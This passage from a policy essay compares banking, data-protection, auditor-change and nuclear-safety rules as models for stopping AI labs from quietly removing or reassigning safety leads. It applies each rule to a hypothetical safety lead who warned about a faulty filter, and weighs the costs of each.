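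Germany goes further. A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer can dismiss that officer only for a serious reason. Leistritz, an engineering company, dismissed its officer in 2018 as part of a reorganisation, and the German courts did not accept that as a serious enough reason. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice allowed Germany to keep its stricter rule, provided that companies can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job.

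US securities rules let a listed company replace its auditor but require it to explain the change within four business days. The company must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the two had disagreed about the accounts or the audit in roughly the past two years. It must also file a letter from the auditor saying whether the auditor agrees with this statement. Dyck and colleagues could tell from these filings that companies had initiated 91% of the auditor changes that followed an auditor's exposure of a fraud.

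If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, a similar rule requires the company to describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director has written about it. These rules apply to Google and Meta, but they don't cover a safety lead who is neither a director nor a top executive.

Nuclear regulators also consider how retaliation affects the employees who remain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids the companies it licenses from retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns, and can fine them or suspend a licence. It also expects each company to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC. Its guidance suggests that senior staff review proposed dismissals and other serious personnel decisions in advance, to check for retaliation and for the effect on colleagues.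 If the NRC thinks staff at a plant have become afraid to speak, it can ask the company in a public letter how it will address the problem.

The case of George Galatis, one of the employees in the fraud study, shows what the NRC can do. Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, raised concerns about how its Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut handled spent fuel. His co-workers shunned him, and he later said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't." In 1996, while the plant's reactors were shut, the NRC ordered the company to bring in an independent team to oversee how it dealt with employees' concerns. The order came too late to help Galatis much, but it gave the company a strong reason to treat employees better when they raised concerns in the future.

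### A quiet reassignment under each rule

In the earlier example, a safety lead warned her boss on 2 March about a faulty virus filter. The company could have quietly reassigned her on 23 March and given her team to someone else before the model launched in April. Whistleblower law would probably have done little to help her. The other rules would each have required something more if they had applied to labs.

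Under the Basel principles, the chief executive would have had to take the plan to the directors before 23 March. A careful director would have asked what the lead was working on, and might have learned about the filter a month before the launch. The lab would also have had to announce that she was no longer in the post and tell its supervisor why. No US agency supervises labs the way banking regulators supervise banks, so somebody would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency.

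Under the GDPR's rule, the lab could not have moved her because of the email, and it would have had a hard time arguing that losing her team was no penalty. But she or a regulator would still have had to show that the email was the reason. The German version would have helped her far more, because the lab would have needed a serious reason even if nobody could prove a bad motive, and a reorganisation would probably not have been enough.

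Under a rule like the one for auditors, the lab would have had four business days to state whether she had disagreed with management over a model's safety. She could have said in writing whether that statement was right. The public would have known about the dispute by the end of March, before the launch. Under any of the other rules, outsiders would have learned less or learned it later.

Under the nuclear industry's approach, managers would have reviewed the move in advance and asked how it would look to her team. Afterwards, a regulator could have interviewed the team and asked the company to show that people were still reporting failed tests.

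| Rule | Could the lab still move her in March? | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel principles | Yes, if the directors agreed | That she had left the post | The directors may rely on what the chief executive tells them |
| GDPR | Yes, unless the email was the reason | Little, unless a case became public | Somebody must prove the reason |
| German rule on data protection officers | Probably not | Little, unless a case became public | A weak lead is hard to replace |
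| US rule on auditor changes | Yes | Whether there was a disagreement, in both sides' words | The company may deny it, and she may be afraid to reply |
| US nuclear rules | Yes, if the review found no retaliation | Something, if the regulator published a letter | It needs an inspector with real powers |

### What the rules would cost

An incompetent safety lead is also a danger, because someone who can't tell a serious test result from a faulty one will waste the company's time and may let the serious one through. The German rule would protect that person almost as well as it protects a good lead. It might also tempt a struggling lead to behave like the poor performers in the Hamburg experiment and send an alarming memo just before a performance review. The Court of Justice's exception for officers who fail at the job helps only if a company can prove the failure, and performance in safety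 work is rarely easy to measure.

Board approval takes time, and labs change quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, a security lead who was making things worse might have needed replacing the same day. But directors can meet by video at short notice, and a rule could let the chief executive act first in an emergency and seek approval within a week. Requiring approval would also make very frequent reorganisations more awkward, which might be an advantage, because none of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness lasted a year.

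Disclosure can hurt the lead. If OpenAI had been required to file its reasons within four days of dismissing Ryan Beiermeister, the allegation about her conduct, which she denies, would have gone on an official record before she had much chance to answer it. A lead who leaves because of illness would have to choose between revealing it and letting people guess. It would be kinder to make the lab publicly disclose only whether there had been an unresolved disagreement about safety. A regulator could receive any other reasons in confidence.

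Even this limited rule would give managers a motive to keep disagreements off paper, as Attaullah Baig says one of his managers did at WhatsApp. A lab that had to report written disagreements might prefer its safety lead to raise them by phone. Some leads might also accept a generous settlement in return for signing a statement that there had been no disagreement, so the rule would have to forbid such deals.

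A company could avoid any of these rules by renaming the job or, as OpenAI did with preparedness, dividing it up. A rule for labs would have to apply to whoever performs certain duties, such as deciding whether a model has passed its dangerous-capability tests, regardless of job title. It would also have to treat splitting up those duties as a removal.

The HBOS case is a warning against relying on approval alone. The bank's directors had a KPMG report in their favour, and the regulator accepted it. Both would probably have approved Moore's removal if a rule had required their approval. The settlement kept his side of the story from the public until after the bank had failed.

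The rule on auditor changes looks like the best for labs to copy first. A chief executive could still replace a poor lead, and the lab would have to produce little more than a short statement. If the board also had to approve the change, directors would see the lead's objection before they voted. A ban on dismissal would protect a good lead better, but it would be much harder to undo if the lead turned out to be bad.
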